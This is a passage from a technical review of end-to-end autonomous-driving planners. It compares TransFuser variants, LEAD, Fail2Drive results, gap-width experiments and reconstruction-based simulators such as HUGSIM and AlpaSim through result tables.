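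| Output | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Static collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Path and most likely speed | 40 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Path and weighted speed | 50 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

In an otherwise identical network, choosing the most likely speed led to 50% more vehicle collisions than using the weighted average. Waypoints led to slightly fewer vehicle collisions than the weighted average but more collisions with static objects. One weakness of waypoints is that they all coincide when the car plans to stand still, so they no longer indicate which way to steer.

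Jaeger and colleagues also tested a version of TransFuser that chooses between candidates, as DiffusionDrive does. They had it predict two sets of waypoints, trained only the set closer to the expert's, and added a classifier to choose between them. The car completed more of its routes (96% instead of 90%), but vehicle collisions rose from 0.70 to 1.13 per kilometre. Committing to one removes the caution that comes from averaging the options, so the car can drive at full speed when the classifier chooses wrongly.

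This may not happen with every planner that commits to one option. In BevAD, diffusion led to fewer collisions with road users and related infractions than direct prediction. The two experiments differ in their training data, their networks and how they produce options, so we can't tell from them whether DiffusionDrive would collide less if it averaged its speeds.

### TransFuser++

These changes led to TransFuser++. It keeps TransFuser's fusion of camera and LiDAR but uses the transformer decoder, the shifted training images, and a path with a weighted speed. Jaeger and colleagues added the changes one after another and measured the driving score in the two new towns and on Longest6, whose towns were in the training data:

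| Change | New towns | Longest6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt TransFuser | 39 | 40 |
| Transformer decoder instead of averaging | 43 | 57 |
| Shifted and rotated training images | 49 | 66 |
| Path and weighted speed | 50 | 64 |
| Training in two stages | 54 | 67 |
| Three times as much data | 60 | 69 |
| Memory for stop signs | 70 | not applicable |

In two-stage training, the encoders first learn only the auxiliary tasks, such as detecting vehicles, and then the whole network trains together. The encoders have to keep training in the second stage, because freezing them and training only the planning part of the network lowered the score in the new towns to 44.

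The largest single gain in the new towns came from a hand-written rule. CARLA requires the car to stop on a marking painted on the road, but the bonnet hides this marking from the camera once the car is on top of it. The network detected the sign, slowed down, and then drove on when the marking disappeared from view. The rule stores the position of the last detected stop sign and brakes until the car has obeyed it. Stop sign infractions fell from 1.35 to 0.26 per kilometre. (Longest6 does not penalise them.)

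TransFuser++ takes only 14% longer per frame than the rebuilt TransFuser. Its advantage was less consistent on the hidden routes of the CARLA leaderboard, where it scored 53 and a retrained copy of the original TransFuser scored 55. A variant of TransFuser++ that outputs waypoints scored 62. Jaeger and colleagues could not explain this difference between output types, which did not appear in the public towns.

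### A stopped car that stays stopped

The inertia problem, in which a planner stops and then fails to start again, comes from another regularity in the training data. Suppose the expert waits 20 seconds at a red light. At two recorded frames a second, this gives 40 training examples, and in 37 of them the expert does not move during the next 2 seconds. A network that receives the car's speed as input can get all 37 right by predicting no movement whenever the speed is zero. When this network drives, the same rule keeps a stopped car from starting again, because each plan to stay leaves the speed at zero.

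The 2022 TransFuser has no speed input and relies on its creeping rule to start again. Chitta and colleagues tested the effects of a speed input and of creeping separately:

| Speed input | Creeping | Driving score | Route completed | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 46.4 | 78% | 0.63 |
| no | yes | 56.7 | 92% | 0.62 |
| yes | no | 37.3 | 64% | 0.65 |
| yes | yes | 45.4 | 86% | 0.52 |

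Adding speed as an input lowered the score from 56.7 to 45.4 with creeping and from 46.4 to 37.3 without it. Chitta and colleagues trained each network only once, but 45.4 is below the 49.5 scored by the worst of the three regular copies.

The creeping rule acts only after the car has been stationary for 55 seconds, longer than a normal wait at a red light, and moves it at most 6 metres. This gives the network a new view of the scene and, if speed is one of its inputs, a nonzero speed reading. Creeping caused almost no additional infractions when the network had no speed input. When it had one, creeping restored 22 percentage points of route completion but made the penalty factor much worse.

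Chitta and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in the training data causes the stalling that occurs without a speed input. Even a single image can contain signs that the car is standing still, such as a vehicle very close in front.

A speed input doesn't always cause stalling, either. TransFuser++ receives its speed and never got blocked in the two new towns, while the rebuilt TransFuser got blocked 0.21 times per kilometre. Jaeger and colleagues did not test TransFuser++ without the speed input, so it is unclear which of their changes prevented stalling.

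### Planners that continue their own motion

A moving car can fall into a similar pattern by continuing what it is already doing, as Ego-MLP's results on nuScenes suggested. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving planners a false speed reading. The paper compared VAD with its own planner, AdaptiveAD, which has one branch that interprets the scene without data on the car's motion, another that uses this data, and a network that combines the two.

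| Speed reading | VAD, PDM score | AdaptiveAD, PDM score | VAD, Bench2Drive success | AdaptiveAD, Bench2Drive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 81.2 | 86.4 | 16.9% | 19.2% |
| half the true speed | 78.5 | 84.6 | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 67.9 | 76.6 | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| zero | 51.5 | 61.4 | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 metres per second | 22.1 | 30.7 | 0% | 0% |

Both planners depend heavily on the speed reading. On NAVSIM, AdaptiveAD loses 25 points when the reading is zero and the other planner loses 30, but on Bench2Drive both lose about 13 percentage points. Separating the branches reduces the dependence but does not remove it.

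Some of this dependence is legitimate. A car at 50 km/h needs a different plan from a stationary one in the same place, so any sensible planner should do worse with a false speed reading. We therefore can't tell from the size of the drop how much of the dependence is a shortcut. Readings that are too high do more damage than those that are too low, probably because a plan that is too fast leads to collisions, while one that is too slow mainly loses progress. On nuScenes, VAD's collision rate was 0.63% when the model was given half the true speed and 1.05% when it was given one and a half times the true speed.

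One of the team's ablations shows why this problem is easy to miss in open-loop tests. Splitting the planner into two branches, before any further improvements, reduced the collision rate on nuScenes from 0.22% to 0.15%. But it also increased the average distance from the human's path from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, so the change would have looked like a mistake if distance were the only measure. DiffusionDrive also receives the car's speed and acceleration on NAVSIM, but Tang and colleagues did not test that model.

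A planner can still guess its speed without a speed reading. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) studied a privileged planner that receives the true positions of objects but not its own speed, which they left out because it lowered performance in early experiments. When they raised the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner had apparently learned to associate a higher limit with a faster car and a longer braking distance. A car that is already moving slowly might therefore stop braking, or even accelerate, to match this pattern.

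The same planner also relies on the car's orientation as a sign that the road is clear. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle with oncoming traffic in the next lane, so that it had to wait, and then rotated it step by step. In all four scenes, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was rotated by around 10 to 15 degrees, despite the oncoming traffic. In training, a car at an angle nearly always had a clear road, because the expert, PDM-Lite, starts to turn out only when the road is clear and the training data contains only successful manoeuvres. Training with shifted and rotated positions weakened this shortcut but did not remove it.

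PlanT 2.0 has no cameras or LiDAR, so poor perception can't explain these errors. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect similar errors in sensor-based planners trained in CARLA, because the cause lies in the expert and the data. They did not repeat the experiment with TransFuser++, which learned from the same expert for Bench2Drive.

### Experts with information the learner lacks

*LEAD*, by Nguyen and colleagues, changes the expert instead of the learner. An expert with access to the simulator's data can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The recording then pairs an image of an apparently empty road with a command to brake. Because the image doesn't show the pedestrian, the learner can reproduce the braking only by chance or from another cue that happens to predict it.

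Precise information causes a second problem. An expert that knows the exact speed and position of every vehicle can safely pass with very little room, but a learner that copies the manoeuvre with a small error may hit something. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed this in PlanT 2.0, which sometimes scraped an obstacle by returning to its lane too early. PlanT 2.0 used the same controller as the expert, so the fault lay in the planned path.

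Nguyen and colleagues therefore modified PDM-Lite. Their expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, taking weather and time of day into account. It brakes for visible hazards nearby without relying on an exact forecast, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when turning across traffic. They then trained TransFuser++ on the same amount of data from each expert and changed how the network receives its route:

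| Version | Driving score, updated Longest6 | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| TransFuser++, LEAD expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| GRU removed, target point as a token | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Training on the new expert's demonstrations raised the learner's score on the updated Longest6 by half. Both experts score 73 there themselves, so the new demonstrations were apparently easier to learn from rather than examples of better driving. The gain on Bench2Drive was only 1.4 points, perhaps because its routes are short and TransFuser++ already did well on them.

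The other two changes address the target-point shortcut, which persisted in TransFuser++ despite its better access to the scene. Nguyen and colleagues describe two failures that remained with the new expert. When the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the model failed to plan a coherent path. When the target point was in the next lane, the car steered sharply towards it regardless of traffic. Both failures happened even in clear weather with few other vehicles, so poor visibility was not the cause.

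They blame the sparse route information as well as the GRU. A single target point in the next lane shows where the car should end up but not when to change lanes. The new version also receives the previous and the following target points, which make the shape of the route clearer.

With the shortcut weakened, most infractions became rarer, but the car strayed from its route more often because it no longer steered straight back to the target point after a mistake. The target point had been compensating for TransFuser++'s lack of real recovery skills.

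The final model, TransFuser v6, adds radar, a wider camera view and more training data. It scores 62 on the updated Longest6 and 95.2 on Bench2Drive, where its success rate is 86.8%, compared with 96.6% for its expert. On a much harder test, with routes of about 12 kilometres in a single large town, the model's distance-adjusted score is 14.7 out of 100 when the training data includes that town and 4.0 when it does not. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to imitation itself, because the learner still gets no practice in correcting its own mistakes. They suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

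## Changing one element of a familiar scene

Gerstenecker and colleagues released Fail2Drive in April 2026 to measure how much worse planners perform without the familiar scenarios they can rely on in Bench2Drive. They take an ordinary CARLA route, change one thing about it, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with a pig, and compare how the same planner drives the two versions. They tested TransFuser++, the successor to TransFuser, but not the original.

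### A hundred pairs of routes

The benchmark has 200 routes with an average length of 219 metres, spread across one large CARLA town with residential, industrial and rural areas. They form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same start, goal, roads and traffic settings, but one of them contains something that CARLA's standard scenarios do not. There are 17 kinds of change, in four groups:

| Group | What is new | Correct response |
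|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | animals instead of crossing pedestrians; pedestrians stepping out from behind unfamiliar objects; a car braking hard without brake lights; an ordinary car instead of an emergency vehicle ignoring right of way; partly covered stop signs | slow down or stop, as on the ordinary route |
| Steering around | cars parked at odd angles; construction sites with parts missing or replaced; unfamiliar obstacles | pass the obstacle |
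| New behaviour | a completely blocked road; a wall across the road; pedestrians walking along the lane; a pedestrian crossing while the car passes a construction site | mostly stop and wait, or follow slowly |
| Distractions | construction beside the road; construction in the opposite lane; crowds on the pavement; objects outside the car's path; printed pictures of a child or a red light | drive on normally |

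The pairs differ in what they compare. When an animal replaces a pedestrian, the planner has to brake on both routes, and only the obstacle's appearance changes. The wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians walking in the lane are each paired with the same road without a hazard, where following the lane is enough. A drop in these classes therefore combines the effect of novelty with the effect of having to respond to a hazard at all.

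Planners may not train on the benchmark's routes, scenarios or new objects, though pretraining on other data is fine. For each planner, Gerstenecker and colleagues report the driving score (DS), the success rate (SR) and a combined score, the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{HM}=\frac{2\times\text{DS}\times\text{SR}}{\text{DS}+\text{SR}} .$$

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, and it is zero whenever the success rate is zero. Several results below are zero because no run succeeded, though the car may still have driven part of the route.

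To check that the changed routes are solvable, the researchers extended the rule-based expert PDM-Lite, which scores 96.3 on the ordinary routes and 94.6 on the changed ones. The extension covers exactly these scenarios, so the result doesn't show that hand-written rules cope well with surprises. Bulat and colleagues ran the same expert in their own scenes, with a vending machine standing 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane. It hit the machine in all 36 runs, although the 1.84-metre-wide car always had at least 2.32 metres of free road.

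### How much the planners lose

The table shows results for the four learned planners with a combined score above 70 on the ordinary routes. HiP-AD uses six cameras, SimLingo uses one camera and a vision-language model, and PlanT 2.0 receives true object positions instead of sensor data.

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7% → 56.7% | 72.4 → 61.5 |
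| SimLingo | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3% → 55.0% | 80.9 → 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5% → 61.1% | 80.8 → 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0% → 58.0% | 86.4 → 64.8 |
| Rule-based expert | 95.6 → 94.0 | 97.0% → 95.3% | 96.3 → 94.6 |

TransFuser++ fails about 17 more of every 100 routes when one element of a familiar scene has been changed, but it still does better on the changed routes than the other learned planners.

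Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned planners, and on average the success rate fell by 22.8% of its original value. A drop can be small because a planner already did badly on the ordinary routes, where the other three planners scored between 30 and 53. UniAD's combined score for steering around obstacles rose by 84% when the obstacles changed, but only from about 7 to 13.

The four stronger planners differ much less from each other than the four groups of changes do. The table gives the combined score on the changed routes, with the relative change from the ordinary ones in brackets:

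| Group | TransFuser++ | SimLingo | HiP-AD | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 77.0 (−8%) | 71.1 (−9%) | 70.9 (−6%) | 86.6 (−6%) |
| Steering around | 40.4 (−31%) | 45.9 (−32%) | 40.8 (−27%) | 36.2 (−44%) |
| New behaviour | 47.2 (−44%) | 31.2 (−64%) | 42.6 (−47%) | 36.7 (−60%) |
| Distractions | 93.7 (−2%) | 86.8 (−6%) | 82.3 (+4%) | 82.9 (−14%) |

Results for a single class are much less precise than these, because there are only about six pairs per class and each planner drove each route three times. CARLA also isn't repeatable. Bulat and colleagues ran one of their scenes five times with the same traffic seed, and the driving score was 53.7 in some runs and 32.2 in others because the physics engine diverged after a collision.

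### A blocked road and a printed one

In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road for 60 seconds and then disappear, so a planner that stops and waits can finish the route without an infraction. The combined score fell by 69.5% for PlanT 2.0 and by 26.7% for TransFuser++, the smallest drop of the four. TransFuser++ must therefore have handled a good share of these routes.

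In this scenario, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle blocking its way but still planned to drive on at full speed. A likely reason is that the expert recordings it was trained on never show a car waiting in front of a completely closed road, because CARLA's standard obstacles always leave a way past.

All four planners' combined scores fell from around 100 on the empty road to 0 when the wall was added. In four of the five cases, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle there. The photograph partly explains why a camera-only planner would fail, but TransFuser++ also has LiDAR, which measures a solid surface regardless of what is printed on it, and it drove into the wall too.

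The photograph can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth wall is plain brick and no planner succeeded there either (a score of 0). SimLingo did react to one wall by trying to change lanes, but there was no way around it.

TransFuser++ receives the laser points, but it interprets them with a learned network that was never trained to brake for a flat surface across the road. The hand-written braking rule in the 2022 TransFuser does not depend on training and might have helped here at low speed.

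When a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane, the car should follow at a distance or overtake safely. The planners often got too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, with collisions in 87% of runs. SimLingo also generates descriptions of its driving, and these often had it following a car or cyclist that did not exist. Gerstenecker and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the phrases in its training data.

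It is less clear whether the false descriptions caused any of the collisions. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared SimLingo's driving on Bench2Drive with and without generated text. The text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

### Steering around unfamiliar obstacles

Unfamiliar obstacles in the lane were the hardest part of the steering group. TransFuser++ scored 22.8, and the other three models scored between 11.4 and 11.9. The obstacles are large and easy to see, yet in one example TransFuser++ predicts no bounding box for an object that the lidar points clearly outline. So this failure, unlike the one at the blocked road, already shows up in perception. Unusual graphics are unlikely to be the cause, since many of the new objects come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones.

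Perception errors do not always cause driving failures. When a parked car stood at an unusual angle, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted its bounding box at the usual angle for parked cars in CARLA. TransFuser++ still got past some of these cars.

The construction sites come closest to a controlled experiment on what triggers a lane change, because the researchers removed parts one at a time:

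| Planner | What they removed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | main warning sign | 33.2 → 0 |
| SimLingo | main warning sign | 75.7 → 56.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | traffic cones | 100 → 0 |

The most convincing result is for PlanT 2.0, which succeeded in every run at the complete site but in none when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained. The model had evidently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to a blocked lane.

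TransFuser++'s drop from 33 to 0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score of 33 means it had almost certainly failed most of the ordinary versions already, and a few more failures were enough to cause the drop. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ has overfitted to the pattern a construction site makes in LiDAR data, because SimLingo, which has no LiDAR, did better than TransFuser++ without the sign. But the two planners differ in many other ways, so removing the sign from only the camera image or only the LiDAR scan would be a better test.

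### What held up

Changes that required only slowing down had little effect, lowering performance by 7.2% on average. Covering parts of a stop sign with snow or stickers made no difference to three of the four planners. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of runs, up from 6%. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

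TransFuser++ and HiP-AD responded more reliably to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, probably because long, upright legs make an animal look more like a pedestrian. HiP-AD placed its bounding boxes around the legs. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did. They seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles do this.

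A planner that braked for anything unusual could do well in this group, but it would do poorly in the distraction group. TransFuser++ scored 93.7 there, only 2% less than on the ordinary routes, so a habit of braking for anything unusual does not explain why it brakes for animals. More likely, it already slows for objects ahead, and a new object triggers the same response if it looks or moves enough like a familiar one. Steering around an obstacle is harder because the planner has to choose a side, check for oncoming traffic and return to its lane. Scores for steering around obstacles were low even when the obstacles were familiar.

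PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo were more easily distracted and drove about 10% slower on these routes. SimLingo slowed down for a construction site in the neighbouring lane but drove on in most runs, while PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre. PlanT 2.0 also swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line, where a traffic cone might stand at a construction site.

### When the planner knows where everything is

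PlanT 2.0 can't overlook an obstacle, yet it lost 25% of its combined score, more than any of the six sensor-based planners. It also scored below TransFuser++ on the changed routes. Better perception alone would therefore not fix these failures.

This doesn't show what share of TransFuser++'s failures comes from planning. PlanT 2.0 is a different network with its own shortcuts, and its input may encourage them, because a cone's position stands out much more in a short list of objects than in a camera image. The individual cases for TransFuser++ are mixed. It drove into a vehicle it had detected, which suggests a planning failure, and into an obstacle it hadn't detected, which suggests a perception failure.

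Another experiment suggests that perception matters more once something forces the planner to respect what it detects. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a hand-written check around an existing planner, which rejects any trajectory that scores too low on collisions, road edges and similar criteria. If it rejects every trajectory, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre such as reversing or passing on the left, and the same check has to approve it. The table shows what each addition did for SparseDriveV2, a camera-based planner, averaged over the ordinary and changed routes:

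| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| with the check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| with the check and better object detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| with recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| the same, with true object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check alone prevented most collisions but lowered the success rate, because a car that only rejects bad plans often stands still. In the complete system, replacing the detected object positions with the true ones raised the success rate by another 7 points. PlanT 2.0 has the same kind of information but no rule that stops it from planning a path through an object.

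The system is not ready for a real road because the vision-language model typically takes more than 4 seconds to plan a recovery manoeuvre, and CARLA pauses while it does so.

### Do the planners take free space into account?

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the planners rely on fixed associations, such as changing lanes whenever there is a construction sign, instead of reasoning directly about drivable space. In their summary, they make the stronger claim that the models fail to learn the basic concepts of free and occupied space.

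A planner that decided by free space alone should treat two equally wide gaps alike, whatever objects form them. Bulat and colleagues varied the width of a gap in scenes built with Fail2Drive's tools, which Fail2Drive itself doesn't do. They count a gap as blocked if it is narrower than 2.30 metres, which leaves some margin for mirrors and steering.

When two parked cars formed the gap, TransFuser++ usually tried to drive through if the gap was at least about 2.67 metres wide, and stopped if it was narrower. At widths of about 2.79 metres or more, it passed without contact in most runs. Its decision therefore depended on the width, and its threshold was close to the narrowest gap it could usually clear. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has no concept of free space.

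Then the researchers formed the gap with two street barriers and a vending machine, and narrowed it from 3.06 to 2.32 metres. TransFuser++ tried to drive through at every width, and usually scraped the barriers when the gap was narrower than about 2.69 metres. So between 2.32 and 2.67 metres, it mostly stopped for cars but never for barriers. The pattern-matching explanation predicts this kind of inconsistency, but the two scenes also differ in layout, so the type of object may not be the only cause.

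TransFuser++ made the opposite error with a vending machine on its own. When the machine stood half a metre or more into the lane but left enough room to pass, the model did not continue in 25 of 36 runs, passed cleanly in 8 and touched the machine in 3. On a more open road, with two waste bins beside the same machine, it passed in every run.

It also passed 14 objects, including a playground slide, a trampoline and a barbecue grill, in all 42 runs. Each stood half a metre into the lane, leaving about 8 metres of free road. Passing them probably required little or no steering, so a planner that ignored the objects would have done just as well.

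TransFuser++ had the most trouble with gaps in moving traffic. At a left turn across oncoming cars, Bulat and colleagues identified 29 cases where the gap was too short and the car should have waited. TransFuser++ waited in none of them, and the rule-based expert waited in 13. Whether a gap counts as too short depends on a chosen safety margin of half a second, so these cases are less clear-cut than ones where the gap is physically too narrow.

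These results best support a narrower claim than the original one, namely that TransFuser++ has learned to judge the width of gaps between parked cars but doesn't do so reliably for other objects or for gaps that open and close.

SimLingo tried to drive through every gap between the parked cars, including the fully closed one. One of three trained copies of PlanT 2.0 stopped in 3 of its 12 blocked runs, and the other two never stopped in theirs.

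### Later entries

TransFuser++ no longer has the best result on the changed routes. *AutoAgent0* lists three newer planners that do better:

| Planner | Success rate | Combined score | Relative change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% → 61.1% | 80.8 → 67.5 | −16% |
| TransFuser v6 | 93.3% → 70.7% | 91.7 → 74.8 | −18% |
| BevAD | 83.3% → 68.7% | 85.3 → 74.9 | −12% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% → 75.0% | 93.3 → 78.3 | −16% |

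The newer planners score higher on the changed routes mainly because they drive better in general. Their scores drop from ordinary to changed routes by almost the same proportion as those of older planners. TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive fail 5 to 7% of the ordinary routes and 25 to 29% of the changed ones.

Adding hand-written skills narrows the gap much more. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trained planner with separate programs for passing obstacles, joining traffic and obeying signs, which can take over the steering, the speed or both. This raised BridgeDrive's combined score on the changed routes from 78.3 to 91.4 and SimLingo's from 62.2 to 87.1. But the researchers used 68 of the 200 routes to develop the final version, so these scores can't be fairly compared with those of planners that had never been exposed to the scenarios.

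An earlier version, developed only on other CARLA routes, raised the success rate of AutoMoT, a planner based on a vision-language model, from 64% to 82% over all 200 routes. The final version reached 89%, so most of the gain did not depend on tuning for this benchmark.

None of these comparisons includes a Fail2Drive result for DiffusionDrive. The most similar planner tested is BridgeDrive, which also refines anchors by diffusion. The version tested on Fail2Drive uses the sensor encoder of TransFuser v6, so the two planners are useful to compare. BridgeDrive succeeds on 75.0% of the changed routes and TransFuser v6 on 70.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

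The diffusion stage also doesn't seem to teach a planner when to stop. In the scene with the two parked cars, TransFuser v6 stopped in all 12 blocked runs. BridgeDrive drove into the gap every time, and in one case pushed a parked car 55 metres down the road.

DiffusionDrive might do the same, but that is a guess. There is reason to expect trouble with obstacles in its lane, because it usually fails at overtaking on Bench2Drive, where the obstacles are familiar. Ling and colleagues list its success rate for overtaking there as 26.7%, compared with 57.8% for TransFuser++.

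## Driving in simulators rebuilt from real recordings

Newer simulators combine closed-loop driving, as in CARLA, with images of real streets, as in NAVSIM. They rebuild a recorded street in 3D, so the car can leave the recorded path and still receive nearly photographic camera images.

### Twenty-eight kinds of safety event

NavSafe-∞, a benchmark that Bao and colleagues released in September 2026, tests planners on dangerous events in photorealistic simulation. Its 280 scenarios come from real driving logs and cover 28 kinds of event. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result, that the best of 20 learned planners succeeds in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%, but does not mention what information the rule-based planner receives. If it has a map and the true positions of all road users, as PDM-Closed does on NAVSIM, part of its lead comes from perfect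 perception.

*AutoAgent0* gives results for the camera-only Latent TransFuser (LTF) and for DiffusionDrive. It also shows how each planner does inside the AutoAgent0 runtime, with its safety check and recovery manoeuvres:

| Planner | Success rate | With AutoAgent0 | Driving score | With AutoAgent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 21.0% | 52.3% | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| LTF | 27.7% | 60.5% | 53.0 | 74.8 |
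| SparseDriveV2 | 48.8% | 63.6% | 65.3 | 77.7 |
| DrivoR | 50.7% | not tested | 64.7 | not tested |

DiffusionDrive does worse than LTF on this benchmark, although its PDM score on NAVSIM is more than four points higher. LTF's lead is about 19 of the 280 scenarios, so some of it may depend on which scenarios the benchmark contains.

LTF outperforms DiffusionDrive in three of the four groups of events. The difference is largest for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, where LTF succeeds in 25.0% of cases and DiffusionDrive in 11.7%. DiffusionDrive leads only for traffic incidents, 22.2% to 15.6%. Those percentages fit a group of only 30 scenarios, in which case DiffusionDrive's lead would be two scenarios per run.

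The runtime more than doubles the success rates of LTF and DiffusionDrive without retraining them. It uses object detections from BridgeDrive, so the planners gain a second perception system as well as new manoeuvres. The results do not separate the effects of these two changes. Driving also becomes rougher, with the comfort score falling from 98 to 79 for LTF and to 72 for DiffusionDrive.

Choosing better among a planner's own candidate trajectories helps far less. Zhang and colleagues used their probe, which predicts a trajectory's quality from a network's internal values, to choose among ReCogDrive-IL's candidates on NavSafe-∞. The success rate rose only from 29.4% to 31.1%.

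### From a recording to a street the car can drive through

A reconstruction starts from recorded camera images and the position of the camera for each one. HUGSIM uses Gaussian splatting, like NAVSIM's second version. To fit the coloured blobs to a scene, a program renders the views that the cameras recorded, compares the result with the real images and adjusts the position, size, colour and opacity of the blobs until the two match. The colour of a pixel is

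$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j),$$

where the blobs along the line of sight are numbered from near to far, $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel. If the line of sight meets a lorry blob with an opacity of 0.8 and then a hedge blob with an opacity of 0.9, the lorry supplies 80% of the colour and the hedge $0.2\times0.9$, or 18%. NeuroNCAP uses an older method, a neural radiance field, in which a network computes the colour and density at any point in space.

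Vehicles have their own blobs, separate from the street, so HUGSIM can move or remove them and insert new ones. During a test, it renders new images from wherever each plan has taken the car, which makes it a closed-loop test, as *RiSE-Drive* (2026) points out. NAVSIM's second version can't do this because it renders its views in advance.

The reconstructed street is sure to look right only near the recorded path, because no camera recorded it from anywhere else. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated training data in HUGSIM and, to avoid visible flaws in the images, discarded every drive that strayed too far from the recording (*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

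### Four simulators and what they score

| Simulator | Drives | Other traffic | After a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP | staged near-crashes | one stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle | the run counts as a collision |
| HUGSIM | 436 scenarios, up to 100 seconds | extra cars in 81% of scenarios | the drive ends |
| AlpaSim | 433 clips of 20 seconds | replays the recording | zero if the planner is at fault |
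| Odyssey | 100 city routes, up to 100 seconds | replays the recording | the drive continues |

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) models its scenes on the collision-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, Europe's safety rating programme for new cars. In each scene, a crash is likely unless the planner reacts quickly. Gao and colleagues report collision rates of 89% for UniAD and 93% for VAD. *NeuroNCAP* reports that both planners failed even though they had perceived their surroundings accurately.

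DiffusionDrive collides in 37.5% of its NeuroNCAP runs, according to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026). Retraining it on scenes with an aggressive vehicle, each paired with a trajectory that avoids the collision, lowered the rate to 30.8%. Retraining it to brake as hard as possible in those scenes worked nearly as well, lowering the rate to 33.1%. Stopping usually avoids the crash when there is one dangerous vehicle and no cross traffic, so a NeuroNCAP result is weak evidence of whether a planner chose a sensible manoeuvre.

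HUGSIM has four levels of difficulty. The easiest has no inserted cars, and in the hardest, most of the inserted cars steer at the ego vehicle. Its HD-Score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average mark across all time steps. The marks cover collisions, staying on the road, safe distances and comfort. A car that completes 60% of a route with an average mark of 0.8 scores 48 out of 100.

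This score depends mostly on the inserted cars. A replay of the human drive does not react to them, and it scores 88 in scenarios without inserted cars and 15 in scenarios with them. The original LTF follows the same pattern. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reports scores for it of 66.1 on the easy level, 15.5 on medium, 12.0 on hard and 11.7 on extreme.

Even a planner without cameras can do well when there is little interaction with traffic. Löwens and colleagues tested their camera-free MemoryDrivoR on HUGSIM's nuScenes scenarios, in drives of up to 56 seconds. It scored 32.2, compared with 36.4 for the version with cameras.

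In AlpaSim and Odyssey, by contrast, traffic never reacts to the car, so on AlpaSim the vehicle behind often hits the car if its planner is cautious. Odyssey's streets are mostly uncongested, and its route points often lie outside the lane, so a planner that steers straight at them can hit something.

### LTF and DiffusionDrive on the same thousand scenes

NVIDIA, which develops AlpaSim, co-organised a public challenge in 2026. One track used 1,000 hidden scenes from nuPlan and gave planners only camera images. Each scene replays part of the human drive, then the planner controls the car for 5 seconds. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 metres from the human's path. Otherwise the score depends on how far the car travels, with full marks for covering 80% of the human's distance.

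Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, give these results, including their own extension of LTF, GuardLTF:

| Planner | Average scene score | Distance per incident |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.778 | 0.27 km |
| LTF, public version | 0.921 | 0.83 km |
| LTF, organisers' best entry | 0.944 | 0.98 km |
| GuardLTF | 0.976 | 2.28 km |

The scenes behind these distances are short. In the researchers' own validation set, the car covers about 22 metres per scene. If the hidden scenes are similar, DiffusionDrive has an incident in roughly one scene in 12 and LTF in one in 37.

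The comparison does not isolate the planning method, because the DiffusionDrive entry is the version that Tian and colleagues retrained with simulated recovery examples for NAVSIM, while the LTF is a newer model that the organisers' side prepared for this challenge.

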